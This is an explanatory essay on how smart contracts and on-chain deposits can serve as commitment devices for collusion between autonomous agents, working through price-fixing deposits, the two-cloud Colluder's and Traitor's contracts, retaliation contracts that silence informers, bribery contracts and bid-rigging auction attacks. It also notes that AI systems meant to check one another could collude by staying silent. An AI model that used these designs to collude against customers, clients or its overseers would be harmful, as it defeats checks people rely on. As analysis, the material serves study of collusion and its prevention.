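# Smart contracts and on-chain escrow as commitment devices for collusion between AI agents

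## How a smart contract can bind an agent

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. People use smart contracts to trade, lend and run auctions with strangers they could never sue. The rules apply to anyone who sends the contract money, including autonomous software agents, which are programs that act for an owner with little supervision. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether agents could use smart contracts to collude, which means to cooperate at the expense of customers, an auctioneer or the people who deployed them. Each colluder usually gains by breaking the deal, and no court will enforce it, but a smart contract that holds the colluders' money might.

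### Blockchains, contracts and escrow

A blockchain is a shared ledger. Many computers each hold a copy and add transactions to it in batches called blocks. For each block, one party, the block producer, chooses which waiting transactions to include and in what order. The other computers check the block and add it to their copies. Nobody can change an old entry unnoticed, because the altered copy would no longer match the others.

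Ethereum, the best-known blockchain of this type, stores programs as well as payments. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page of Ethereum's official documentation, describes a smart contract as code and data with its own address and balance of money. No user controls the contract. Users send it transactions that trigger its functions, and the network runs those functions exactly as written. By default, nobody can delete the contract or undo what it has done. The page compares a smart contract to a vending machine, which gives a snack to anyone who puts in the right money, without a shop assistant. The comparison comes from Nick Szabo, who proposed smart contracts in the 1990s.

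In ordinary escrow, a buyer and a seller leave money with a third person, who releases it once the goods arrive. In on-chain escrow, the contract takes that person's place. The documentation for Vyper, a programming language for contracts, gives an example called *Safe Remote Purchases*. For an item that costs 100 dollars, the seller first locks 200 dollars in the contract. The buyer then locks another 200, 100 for the price and 100 as a deposit. The seller ships the item. When the buyer confirms that it has arrived, the contract sends 100 back to the buyer and 300 to the seller. Until the buyer confirms, each has more money locked in the contract than the item is worth, so both want to complete the trade.

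The buyer has to confirm because the contract has no other way to register that a parcel has arrived. A contract can read only what is on its own blockchain, such as who paid how much to whom. It cannot fetch a shop's price list or a courier's records, because all the computers in the network have to arrive at the same result and an outside source might return different data to different computers. When a contract needs such facts, it gets them from an oracle, a service that reports outside facts in a form that contracts can use.

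### Two sellers and a deposit

In game theory, a commitment device prevents a player from going back on a stated course of action, or penalizes the player for doing so, in a way that others can see. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver is watching. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) describes smart contracts in these terms. A player who deploys one removes some of its own later moves before the others choose, which makes them believe a threat they would otherwise dismiss. A deposit is a milder device that leaves the move available but makes the player lose money for choosing it.

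Suppose two sellers, A and B, each choose a high or low price without knowing the other's choice. The table gives their earnings, with A's first.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| A charges high | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| A charges low | 15, 2 | 5, 5 |

If B charges the high price, A earns 15 by undercutting and 10 by matching it. If B charges the low price, A earns 5 by matching it and 2 by staying high. The low price is therefore A's best choice whatever B does (a "dominant" choice), and the same is true for B. Both charge the low price and earn 5, though both would prefer 10. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its choice alone. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas, and their two moves are usually called "cooperate" (here, the high price) and "defect" (the low price).

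Now let each seller lock a deposit D in a smart contract before choosing. If a seller charges the low price, the contract pays that seller's deposit to the other one. Otherwise the seller gets it back. When both go low the two payments cancel out, and the table becomes:

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| A charges high | 10, 10 | 2 + D, 15 − D |
| A charges low | 15 − D, 2 + D | 5, 5 |

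If its rival prices high, A does better to stay high when 10 > 15 − D, or D > 5. If its rival prices low, A does better to stay high when 2 + D > 5, or D > 3. Any deposit above 5 meets both conditions and makes the high price A's dominant strategy. With D = 6, for example, a seller that undercuts alone ends up with 9 instead of the 10 it would earn by staying high, and its rival ends up with 8. The threat of losing the deposit is therefore enough to keep both sellers' prices high, and the contract returns both deposits.

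The contract must take effect only once both sellers have made their deposits, because a seller that bound itself alone would give its rival the 15. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) argues that, in general, commitments that depend on what the other player does are enough to solve prisoner's dilemmas, but unconditional ones are not. If the contract refunds the deposit when the rival stays out, signing first costs a seller little more than the transaction fee.

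The example so far assumes that the contract catches every breach. If it catches a breach only with probability p, an undercutter facing a high-priced rival expects 15 − pD, and the condition becomes pD > 5. The deposit then has to exceed 10 if the contract catches half of all breaches, and 50 if it catches one in ten, which is five times what a seller earns from the arrangement. False alarms raise the required deposit further. If the contract also takes an innocent seller's deposit with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)D > 5, and the required deposit grows without limit as q approaches p.

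### What the contract depends on

All of this depends on the contract receiving evidence of each seller's price. If the sellers trade on the blockchain itself, the contract can read their prices there. If they sell shoes on a website, somebody has to report the prices, and the sellers must trust whoever does, which is known as the oracle problem. In *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues (2023) argue that oracles tend to bring trusted parties back into a system designed to do without them. They therefore expect blockchain finance to stay largely confined to crypto-assets.

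Schwartzbach (2021) studied a general version of the deposit scheme in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*. The players deposit money and play their game. The contract then receives a signal that depends, partly at random, on what they did, and it repays each deposit minus a penalty set by that signal. Schwartzbach proved that a designer can produce any desired pattern of earnings this way only if the signals reveal essentially everything that happened. Deterring one particular breach requires less information. In the sellers' case, it is enough for a bad signal to be more likely after undercutting than after good behaviour, which is again the condition p > q.

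The required deposits grow with the oracle's error rate. Schwartzbach's example is an honest sale in which an item costs 100 dollars, the seller values it at 50, and an oracle rules on whether the seller shipped it. Under his formulas, if the oracle errs one time in ten, the buyer must deposit 225 dollars and the seller about 56. If it errs four times in ten, the deposits rise to 600 and 150 dollars.

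*On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* (Hubáček and Yeo, 2026) describes a protocol that needs no oracle. The two players watch each other, and after the game each sends the contract a single bit reporting whether the other kept to the plan. If a player is reported for deviating, the contract destroys that player's deposit. The required deposit is the most a player could earn anywhere in the game, minus the least it could earn under the plan, plus one. For the two sellers, that is 15 − 10 + 1 = 6.

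In Hubáček and Yeo's protocol, a player's report never affects its own deposit, so the player neither gains nor loses by lying. One player can therefore extort the other by demanding money for a clean report, and can deploy a second contract that makes the threat binding. Hubáček and Yeo show that the protocol withstands such extortion in a single round if the plan pays both players the same. But their analysis assumes known identities and a court that penalises extortion, and two price-fixers could hardly take their dispute to court.

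The deposit also has to cover the largest gain that cheating could bring on any one day. If one big order raises the undercutter's earnings from 15 to 40, a deposit of 6 is too small and the sellers need more than 30. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, regard this as a general weakness of schemes that catch and fine defectors when payoffs are occasionally extreme. They mention a case in which someone exploited such an imbalance, causing a loss of 20 million dollars. Larger deposits would help, but they tie up money that an agent could use elsewhere, and Schwartzbach proved that for a broad class of schemes the largest deposit must grow in proportion to the loss intended for a cheater.

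Since nobody can reverse what a contract does, mistakes in its code are binding too. Such mistakes are easy to make. In the Vyper escrow contract, only the buyer's confirmation can release the money once the buyer has paid, and the code sets no deadline. If the buyer loses interest or loses the password to the account, all 400 dollars stay in the contract permanently. (Vyper's documentation warns that the example is for learning only.) A contract can also fail as a commitment if its code lets one party withdraw the deposits or replace the rules, because the others then have only that party's promise.

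Finally, every deposit, report and payout is a transaction, and it has no effect until a block producer includes it. If the injured seller has one day to submit proof of undercutting, the cheat can bribe block producers to leave that transaction out until the day is over, and any bribe smaller than D is worth paying. Order also matters, for instance if the contract punishes whichever seller lowered its price first. Sun and colleagues point out that block producers see other people's transactions before they take effect and can profit by placing their own just before or just after them. Ordinary users, however, do not know what will come before their transactions, as Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall*.

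### Courts, reputation and readable source code

People usually make promises credible with a legal contract. According to Schlegel and Sun, these contracts never specify every case and cost a lot to enforce. Courts do not enforce price-fixing agreements at all, and in many countries they punish them. Courts also need someone to summon, which is a problem when the parties are anonymous internet accounts.

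Reputation can sustain collusion without a court. Suppose that the two sellers meet repeatedly, and that after a single undercut both charge the low price forever. Let d be the probability that there is another round. Cooperation earns 10/(1 − d) in expectation, while undercutting now earns 15 + 5d/(1 − d), so cooperation is better when d > 1/2. Sellers who are likely to meet again can therefore keep prices high without a deposit, and perhaps without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion when it is sustained only by the agents' reactions to each other. It requires patience and accurate monitoring, however. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay that compares ways advanced AI systems might bind themselves, adds that a good record can mislead where stakes rise over time, because almost any agent will behave well while little is at stake, whatever it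 intends to do later.

Software agents, unlike people, can also let others read the program that will make their decision. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program to a computer, which runs all the programs and lets each read the text of the others. Tennenholtz proposed a very short program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both sellers submit this program, both charge the high price and earn 10. If one seller submits anything else, the other charges a low price, and the seller who switched earns at most 5. Neither gains by switching, so the two programs form an equilibrium that sustains cooperation even when the sellers play only once and post no deposits.

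Tennenholtz then proved more generally that programs of this type can sustain any outcome the players' strategies can produce, provided that each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it, which is 5 for our sellers. For example, A could always charge the high price while B undercuts half the time, giving A an average of 6 and B an average of 12.5. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) reached an equally general result for two-person games with simple voluntary commitments. Conditional commitment therefore makes many deals possible, including lopsided ones, but does not determine which one the agents will reach.

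If the text of the short program gains a single space in one copy, two cooperative programs will defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the opponent's program to find out what it does. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, instead analyse a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, below a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted length is large enough. Each has to prove that the other finds a proof, which looks circular, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, guarantees that the proof exists. The same team simulated populations drawn from eight programs, in which the more successful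 programs spread. With full mutual transparency, every population ended in complete cooperation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium.

In a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, analysing that code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). Language models may change this, since they can write and interpret programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that the models adapt their strategies to the code they read. The harder obstacle is that a modern AI system is a huge neural network, and reading its weights reveals little about what it will do. Its owner may also refuse to show the weights, or may swap in a different network after the inspection.

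Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the stable outcomes in which neither program randomises are exactly those of the original game. For the two sellers, that means low prices. The same problem arises in the deposit example when p = q, because neither a deposit nor a program can deter a breach that looks just like good behaviour.

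A smart contract avoids part of the difficulty because the published code is the code that runs, and nobody can replace it afterwards unless the code itself permits that. The agents can remain opaque, since their partners need to understand only the contract and the size of the deposit. But the contract does not make an agent's actions outside the blockchain any easier to observe.

### When cooperation is collusion

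Collusion is cooperation between agents that benefits them at the expense of a third party whom the rules are meant to protect. In the sellers' case, the third party is the customer, who pays the high price and is not included in the tables. Duclaux and colleagues use a related definition for AI systems that are supposed to check one another. Under it, the systems collude when they coordinate on an outcome that they prefer and that defeats the purpose of the arrangement. If each system would gain by reporting the other, staying silent has the same incentive structure as the sellers keeping their prices high.

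The same contract could also enforce cooperation that everyone would welcome. If the two sellers were instead two countries sharing a fishing ground, and the high price were a modest catch, the same deposit would protect the fish, with no change to the numbers. Schwartzbach notes that economists have studied refundable deposits as a way to hold countries to environmental agreements. He calls the behaviour that his payment schemes enforce "honest" only "for lack of a better term", since the designer may choose any plan. The Vyper escrow contract also has each side deposit money that it forfeits by walking away, and this harms no outsider. A platform that banned deposits to stop cartels would block that trade too. To tell the two apart, it would have to find out what the parties had promised each other and who would be harmed, and a contract's code may contain neither.

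## Two cloud providers and three escrow contracts

People can use deposits to prevent collusion as well as to collude. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a case where both sides use them. A client needs a large computation but cannot do it or check the result itself. It hires two cloud providers (companies that rent out computing power) to do the same task and accepts their answers if they match. This check fails if the providers agree to send the same wrong answer, which saves each the cost of doing the work.

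In 2017, cryptographic proofs of correct computation typically multiplied the work by a thousand to a billion. Hiring a third cloud and trusting the majority would have cost most companies more than they saved by using the cloud, a saving estimated at 50 to 69 per cent by Dong and colleagues. Dong and colleagues therefore used only two clouds and tried to make collusion between them unprofitable.

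Their analysis uses symbols only. The numbers below are illustrative and satisfy all of their conditions.

| Amount | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Client's payment to each cloud | w | 10 |
| A cloud's cost of doing the computation | c | 6 |
| Arbiter's fee | f | 25 |
| Each cloud's deposit with the client | D | 40 |
| Bribe from one cloud to the other | b | 2 |
| Each cloud's deposit with its fellow colluder | T | 60 |

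The arbiter is a trusted third party who can redo the computation and rule on who cheated. Its fee has to be more than twice w, because otherwise the client would hire the arbiter instead of the clouds.

### The Prisoner's contract

The client and both clouds sign the first contract, and each cloud deposits 40. If the two answers match, the contract pays each cloud 10 and returns its deposit. If they differ, or if one is missing, the client calls the arbiter. A cloud that cheated loses its deposit, of which 25 covers the arbiter's fee and 15 goes to the honest cloud as a bonus. An honest cloud with a cheating partner therefore earns 10 + 15 − 6 = 19. The table lists the first cloud's earnings first.

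| | Cloud 2 answers correctly | Cloud 2 sends the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud 1 answers correctly | 4, 4 | 19, −40 |
| Cloud 1 sends the agreed wrong answer | −40, 19 | 10, 10 |

The two clouds face a prisoner's dilemma. If its partner is honest, a cloud earns 4 by answering correctly and loses 40 by cheating. If its partner cheats, it earns 19 by answering correctly and 10 by cheating too. The deposit D must be large enough that answering correctly earns more in this second case. That requires w − c + D − f > w, so D must exceed c + f, which is 31 here.

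Dong and colleagues model this as a game tree in which one cloud chooses an answer and the other then chooses without seeing it. They prove that the tree has only one sequential equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which every choice must be the best one when the player makes it. In it, both clouds answer correctly and earn 4, though both would prefer 10.

This protection requires each cloud to lock up a deposit of 40 for a job that brings a profit of 4, so a provider with many clients would need a large cash reserve. The contract also does not distinguish fraud from accident, so an honest cloud whose machine fails loses its deposit too.

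### The Colluder's contract

The clouds can escape the dilemma if they can make their promises binding. They do this with a second contract, the Colluder's contract, which they keep secret from the client. The cloud that proposes the deal (the ringleader) locks up 62, a deposit of 60 plus the bribe of 2. The other cloud (the follower) locks up 60. Both agree to submit the same wrong answer. Once the Prisoner's contract has paid out, the Colluder's contract checks what each cloud submitted. If both kept to the plan, they get their deposits back and the follower receives the bribe. If only one did, that cloud takes everything. If neither did, each gets its own money back. The contract needs no oracle, since the clouds submit their answers on the same blockchain.

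With both contracts in force, the earnings are as follows, the ringleader's first.

| | Follower answers correctly | Follower sends the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ringleader answers correctly | 4, 4 | −43, 22 |
| Ringleader sends the agreed wrong answer | 20, −41 | 8, 12 |

The wrong answer is now the better choice for each cloud, whatever the other does. Earlier in the game tree, the ringleader decides whether to propose the deal, and the follower decides whether to join. If either declines, only the Prisoner's contract applies and both earn 4. The follower joins because it earns 12 instead of 4. The ringleader foresees this and proposes the deal because it earns 8 instead of 4. In the only sequential equilibrium, the clouds collude and the client pays 20 for a wrong answer.

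Dong and colleagues require T to exceed (w − c + D − f) + D − b, which is 57 here. A much smaller deposit, anything above 9, would keep each cloud loyal as long as it expected the other to be loyal. But answering honestly would then also be an equilibrium, and a cloud unsure of its partner might prefer it. The larger deposit keeps a cloud loyal whatever it expects its partner to do, even if that is to send some third answer or none.

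The bribe must be smaller than c, or the ringleader would gain nothing by colluding, but it can be zero. Without a bribe, each cloud would still earn 10 instead of 4, so the deposits alone can enforce the deal.

### The Traitor's contract

The client could offer a bigger bonus for honesty, and the clouds could then respond with bigger deposits. Newcastle University's blog post *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (2/2)* calls this an endless loop. The team's solution was to let a cloud betray its partner without breaking the Colluder's contract.

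The follower waits until the ringleader has signed the Colluder's contract and then reports the collusion to the client. The client and the follower sign a third contract, the Traitor's contract. The client pays w + 2D − f, or 65, into it, and the follower pays 25. The follower signs the Colluder's contract only after this. It then submits the agreed wrong answer under the Prisoner's contract and the correct answer under the Traitor's contract. The client then calls the arbiter even though the two public answers match.

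The arbiter finds that both clouds cheated, and both lose their 40. But the follower gets its 25 back along with the client's 65. It also collects the ringleader's bribe of 2, because it appears to have kept to the Colluder's contract. After the computation cost of 6, it has earned −40 + 65 + 2 − 6 = 21.

| What happens | Ringleader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody proposes a deal | 4 | 4 |
| The follower joins and keeps quiet | 8 | 12 |
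| The follower joins and reports | −42 | 21 |

Working backward through the game tree shows that a follower that has joined will report, so a ringleader that proposes a deal can expect to lose 42. The ringleader therefore proposes nothing, both clouds answer correctly, and nobody signs the second or third contract. If a follower did report, the client would collect 80 in forfeited deposits and pay 25 to the arbiter and 65 to the informer, with the ringleader's fine in effect funding the informer's reward. The client's net cost would be 10 for a correct answer that normally costs 20.

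A cloud that makes up a report forfeits its 25 if the arbiter finds that nobody cheated, and ends up with −21. A cloud that cheats alone and then confesses ends up with −36. Only the first cloud to report gets the immunity, much as in the leniency programmes that competition authorities run for cartels. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) adapts the idea to AI agents.

### What the contracts cost to run

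Dong and colleagues wrote all three contracts in Solidity, a programming language for Ethereum, and ran them on the live network in May 2017. The Prisoner's contract cost 65 cents in transaction fees without a dispute and 88 cents with one. The Traitor's contract cost 53 cents and the Colluder's contract 42 cents, so colluding was slightly cheaper than preventing it. Most of the money paid for storing the code, and resetting a used Prisoner's contract for another job cost about one cent. Ether, the currency in which users pay the fees, was worth 87 dollars then and about four times as much by the time of the blog post.

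Anyone can read a public blockchain, and the client may want to keep its data private. The contracts therefore store cryptographic commitments, which hide the answers and prevent anyone from changing them later. A short cryptographic proof shows whether two commitments contain the same answer without revealing it.

These tests measured fees. The prediction about how clouds would behave rests on the proofs alone.

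### Why not a fourth contract?

Once the arbiter steps in, what the client's contracts pay each cloud depends only on whether that cloud cheated. Dong and colleagues conclude that the clouds would gain nothing from a further contract, but the clouds can write one that adds its own penalty.

Suppose each cloud puts another 10 into a fourth contract, which destroys both deposits if the client calls the arbiter after the clouds have submitted the agreed answer. The contract can check this in the Prisoner's contract, as the Traitor's contract already does. Reporting now earns the follower 21 − 10 = 11, while keeping quiet earns it 12, so the follower keeps quiet and the ringleader can safely propose the deal again.

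The clouds would not need the extra money if they put the same clause into the Colluder's contract, where each already has 60 at stake. An informer would then finish with −41. Demanding a larger D would not help the client either. As long as the ringleader's fine funds the reward, any T that meets Dong and colleagues' condition is also large enough to deter reporting in this way. Their theorem is correct for the three contracts it covers, but it does not account for the clouds writing another.

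Secret reporting does not fix the scheme, because the clause punishes both clouds regardless of which one reported. The secrecy is also weak. In the published pseudocode, the client's message opening the Traitor's contract identifies the reporting cloud. *Earn While You Reveal* (2023), which reuses the contract in another setting, suggests publishing only a commitment to its address. But with only two clouds, and a client that calls the arbiter only when it has evidence, the ringleader can still work out who supplied it.

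An informer is harder to identify in a larger group. *Proof of Diligence* (2024) applies the same sequence of deposit, collusion contract and informer's reward to "watchtowers", parties that earn money by checking transactions processed outside a blockchain. It relies on nobody being able to trace a report to a particular watchtower. It also acknowledges that the colluders can detect that someone has reported, and might use this to strengthen their own deposit scheme.

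Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Breaking Omertà* that this weakness is general. They study groups whose members can prove to outsiders that the group has colluded, and they allow the colluders to write any retaliation contract. For every scheme of rewards and fines, there is a retaliation contract that defeats it, provided the colluders can lock up enough money. This remains true when reports are anonymous and when a single report exposes every member. The colluders have the advantage of moving last, because the scheme's designer has to announce it first.

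The amount colluders must lock up to silence one another depends on the size of the group. Kelkar and colleagues describe a scheme that takes a deposit D from each member and withstands retaliation deposits of up to roughly D times one less than the number of colluders. They also show that no scheme can do much better. If D is 40, ten colluders would each need to lock up about 360, which might be more than they can raise, while two would need only about 40 each. The two-cloud case is thus close to the worst one for the client, although Dong and colleagues chose it because of the cost of a third cloud.

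The client might gain more from accepting late reports than from secrecy. Under the Traitor's contract, a cloud must report before the deadline for answers, so the colluders can get their retaliation deposits back soon afterwards. In one of Kelkar and colleagues' settings, a group of servers runs a service continuously, and a customer who pays them for unrecorded access can report them at any time. To keep the customer quiet, the servers would have to hold its deposit forever, which would probably cost the customer more than the access was worth. Accepting late reports would put similar pressure on the clouds.

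All of this assumes that each colluder acts in its own interest. If one company secretly owned both clouds, it would add up the two columns. It would earn 20 by cheating on both sides, earn 8 by being honest and lose 21 by reporting itself, so it would cheat, even without a Colluder's contract. *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* (Gong, 2025) discusses two designs that account for coalitions whose members never harm each other. These designs can only limit the size of such a coalition, and only when the secret loses value as more members learn it.

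### Audits and the arbiter

The client could defend itself more simply by sending a random share s of matching answers to the arbiter. Dong and colleagues exclude this by assuming a "lazy" client, one that calls the arbiter only on clear evidence. Two colluding clouds would together earn 20 if their answers were not checked and lose 80 if they were, an average of 20 − 100s. Two honest clouds earn 8 between them, so collusion earns less than honesty once s is above 12 per cent. Checking one job in eight would cost the client about 3 per job on top of the 20 it pays the clouds.

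No contract between the cloud providers can get around this, because it can only move their money or destroy it. Random checks also make the fourth contract dangerous to its signatories, because a check would cost them their extra deposits even if nobody had talked.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) takes this approach to AI inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Workers in its peer-to-peer network post a bond, and the network temporarily withholds their recent earnings. A worker that fails a random audit loses both. Busier workers have more pay withheld, so the network can audit them less often. The minimum audit rate is about 8 jobs in 10,000 for a worker that handles 200 a day, and 8 in a million for one that handles 20,000.

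Audits and informers both depend on an honest arbiter. With the two clouds, a ruling that nobody cheated is worth 50 to a ringleader who would otherwise lose 42, while the arbiter's fee is only 25. An arbiter that takes bribes would therefore undermine all of the client's contracts. Dong and colleagues assume that the arbiter doesn't take bribes, and point out that the client never has to call it if the clouds are rational. But the threat of calling it deters cheating only if the arbiter is available and credible.

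A smart contract can check a proof itself instead of relying on a trusted arbiter. *VeriLLM* (2025) applies this to AI inference. Any honest verifier can submit a compact cryptographic proof that an output did not come from the promised model, and the contract then overrules the other verifiers. This still requires at least one honest and available verifier, which a client with two colluding clouds does not have.

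### Money from outside

Dong and colleagues also assume that no outside money enters the game. Suppose a business rival of the client offers each cloud 10 for sending the agreed wrong answer. If its partner accepts, a cloud now earns 20 by cheating and 19 by being honest. Collusion becomes an equilibrium under the Prisoner's contract, even without a contract between the clouds. Dong and colleagues recommend a larger deposit in such cases. Here the deposit D would have to exceed 41 instead of 31, but the client can calculate that only if it knows the size of the rival's offer.

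The cloud providers would have to believe that the rival will pay, and a smart contract can also give them that assurance. Dong and colleagues cite Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi, who in 2016 described "criminal smart contracts" for leaking confidential information and for crimes in the physical world. Velner, Teutsch and Luu (2017), in *Smart Contracts Make Bitcoin Mining Pools Vulnerable*, considered an outsider who pays members of a mining pool (a group of Bitcoin block producers, or miners, who combine their computing power) to work against the pool's operator. Because a contract enforces the payments, the members don't have to trust the outsider's intentions or its ability to pay.

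*Smart contracts for bribing miners* (McCorry, Hicks and Meiklejohn, 2018), published a year later, presents three contracts that reward miners for acting in a briber's interest, for instance by reversing past transactions or making a rival currency less useful. Patrick McCorry had also worked on the cloud contracts. In a post on the blog Bentham's Gaze, the three researchers explain that the briber can write its conditions into the contract and the miner can check in advance that the money is there, so neither has to trust the other. They write that the cryptocurrency community had not previously thought such bribery practical, partly because it required some trust and partly because it would be public. The contracts address the need for trust, but miners may still refuse a bribe if news of the attack would lower the value of the coins they are paid in.

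## Auction bidders who commit by contract to pay almost nothing

The cloud providers' contracts punished a colluder that had already broken the agreement. A contract can also act for its owner, for example by bidding in an auction, so that the owner has no chance to cheat. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, showed that bidders with such contracts can sometimes win everything on offer and pay almost nothing. The victim is the seller, which on a blockchain is often the block producer selling space in the next block.

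### Contracts as cuts in a game tree

The attack builds on Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's *Game theory on the blockchain*, which models a game as a tree. Each fork belongs to one player, who chooses a branch, and each path ends in a payoff for everyone. A contract can contain any code, but the other players care only about which moves it leaves its owner, so deploying one amounts to cutting branches at the owner's forks. The owner must leave at least one branch at every fork and make the same cuts at any forks it won't be able to tell apart when it moves.

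In a simple example from Landis and Schwartzbach's *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023), one player has a coin and can hand it over or keep it. The other player can then trigger a nuclear war that destroys both. Without contracts, the first player keeps the coin, because the second player would not carry out a threat of war. With a contract, the second player can bind itself to start the war if the first player keeps the coin, so the first player does best to hand it over.

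When only one player has a contract, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits first and a follower responds. It is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described a dominant firm and its rival this way in 1934. When two players have contracts, the first contract can depend on the second contract's terms. The result is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, which gives the leader more power to punish the follower for making the wrong commitment.

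Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate the difference with the letters that a new British prime minister writes to submarine commanders, telling them what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. If the letters were public and binding, an order to retaliate would deter an attack. But an enemy could commit first, ordering its own submarines to strike if the letters called for retaliation. The prime minister would then have to choose between provoking an attack and leaving the country without a deterrent.

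The two sellers from the first section could use such contracts to keep their prices high without a deposit, as long as the contracts themselves set the prices.

### Three bidders and two items

Suppose a seller offers two identical items to three bidders, who each want one. They value an item at 8, 10 and 12, and everyone knows these values. Each submits a sealed bid, the two highest bidders win and pay what they bid, and the seller breaks ties by drawing lots. The bidder who values an item at 8 will not bid more than that, so the other two each bid just over 8 and win.

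Suppose the bidders can now deploy contracts, and the high bidder goes first. The high bidder's contract will bid two cents if both other bidders deploy contracts that bid one cent, and just over 8, as usual, if they don't. The other two read this contract and decide whether to comply. If they do, the high bidder gets an item for two cents, and the other two tie at one cent and draw lots for the second item.

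| | Value of an item | Earnings in the ordinary auction | Average earnings under the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low bidder | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Middle bidder | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| High bidder | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Seller | | 16 | almost 0 |

The low bidder would otherwise get nothing, so it has reason to join the lottery. The middle bidder gives up a certain gain of 2 for an even chance of gaining 10. The high bidder threatens only to bid as it would have anyway, so if the others refuse, it loses only the cost of the contract.

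The other bidders must also commit by contract. If the middle bidder only promised to bid one cent, it could bid three cents instead and be sure of an item. The leader's contract therefore requires the followers to deploy a specified contract. Like the leader's, each follower's contract reverts to an ordinary bid if any later bidder fails to deploy its own. Checking what an arbitrary program will do is impossible in general, but Landis and Schwartzbach point out that the leader's contract only has to check that the followers have deployed exactly the required text. Tennenholtz's short cooperative program uses the same kind of check, and both are sensitive to small differences in the text.

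Together the bidders gain 15, while the seller loses 16. The difference of 1 is wasted because half the time the low bidder wins an item that the middle bidder values at 2 more. Landis and Schwartzbach measure the bidders' side with the "price of defiance", which is the bidders' total earnings under the attack divided by their total earnings in the ordinary auction. Here it is 21/6, or 3.5. The ratio leaves out the seller, so a high value does not mean that the attack benefits society as a whole.

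### When the other bidders will agree

Suppose n bidders compete for m items, and the leader reserves items for k bidders, including itself. The others draw lots for what remains, so each has a chance of (m − k)/(n − k). In the ordinary auction, winners pay about P, the highest value among the bidders who go home with nothing. A bidder with value v who is not in the reserved group earns v − P by refusing and v(m − k)/(n − k) on average by joining the lottery. Joining is better when

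v/P < (n − k)/(n − m).

With three bidders, two items and one reserved item, the limit is 2. Since P is 8, the leader can recruit anyone who values an item at less than 2 × 8 = 16. The attack therefore works when bidders value the items fairly similarly, but a bidder who values an item far more than the others do will prefer to pay for it.

The leader can win over a bidder who would otherwise refuse the contract by reserving an item for it. Suppose there is a fourth bidder with a value of 40 and a third item. If the bidder with value 12 leads and reserves an item only for itself, the new bidder earns 32 by refusing and about 27 in the lottery, so it refuses. If the leader also reserves an item for the new bidder, the other two still prefer an even chance of the last item to the ordinary auction, and the seller's revenue falls from 24 to a few cents. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that the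 leader can also reserve items for bidders who don't know about the attack and bid as usual, although those bidders would still pay.

Landis and Schwartzbach considered large auctions with randomly drawn values to find out how often the condition holds. They measure congestion by α, the number of surplus bidders divided by the number of items, which is 0.5 in the three-bidder example. They prove that for uniform values, where every value in a range is equally likely, the attack almost always works if α is below 0.53. They also show that the price of defiance is then at least about 1 + α.

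The limit of 0.53 is doubtful. Suppose 150 bidders with values of 1, 2, 3, ..., 150 compete for 100 items. Congestion is 0.5 and the ordinary price is just over 50, so the top bidder earns about 100 by refusing to join the lottery. If another bidder leads and reserves one item for itself, the lottery gives the top bidder 99 chances in 149 of an item worth 150. That averages 99.7, slightly less than the top bidder earns by refusing, so it refuses. When values are evenly spread, the highest-value bidder in the lottery gains about equally from joining and refusing, at any level of congestion and for any k. When values are random, the condition will hold only about half the time for a given k. A leader who sees the values can choose a suitable k and succeed more often, but this does not establish the near-certainty claimed in the theorem. That claim rests on an error in the proof, which changes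 an exponent in a formula taken from earlier work.

Landis and Schwartzbach obtain a similar result for Pareto-distributed values, where a few bidders have much higher values than the rest. This result does not depend on the faulty step. In this case, the attack works up to a congestion level that depends on how extreme the top values are and never exceeds 0.69 in their analysis.

The plan assumes that bidders know one another's values. Landis and Schwartzbach concede that they don't in practice, but argue that in a large auction bidders can infer most of what they need from the general distribution of values. Several services already estimate the fees that Ethereum users need to offer. An error can still make the plan fail. If the middle bidder secretly valued the item at 17 instead of 10, it would refuse, because it would earn 9 by refusing and only 8.5 on average in the lottery, and the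 ordinary auction would go ahead. Bidders who dislike risk are also harder to recruit, because the leader is offering them a gamble in place of a certain gain.

### Who gets to lead

In the three-bidder example, any bidder could lead, and each earns twice as much by leading as it does on average by following. The high bidder earns 12 as leader and an average of 6 if someone else leads. The corresponding figures are 10 and 5 for the middle bidder and 8 and 4 for the low bidder.

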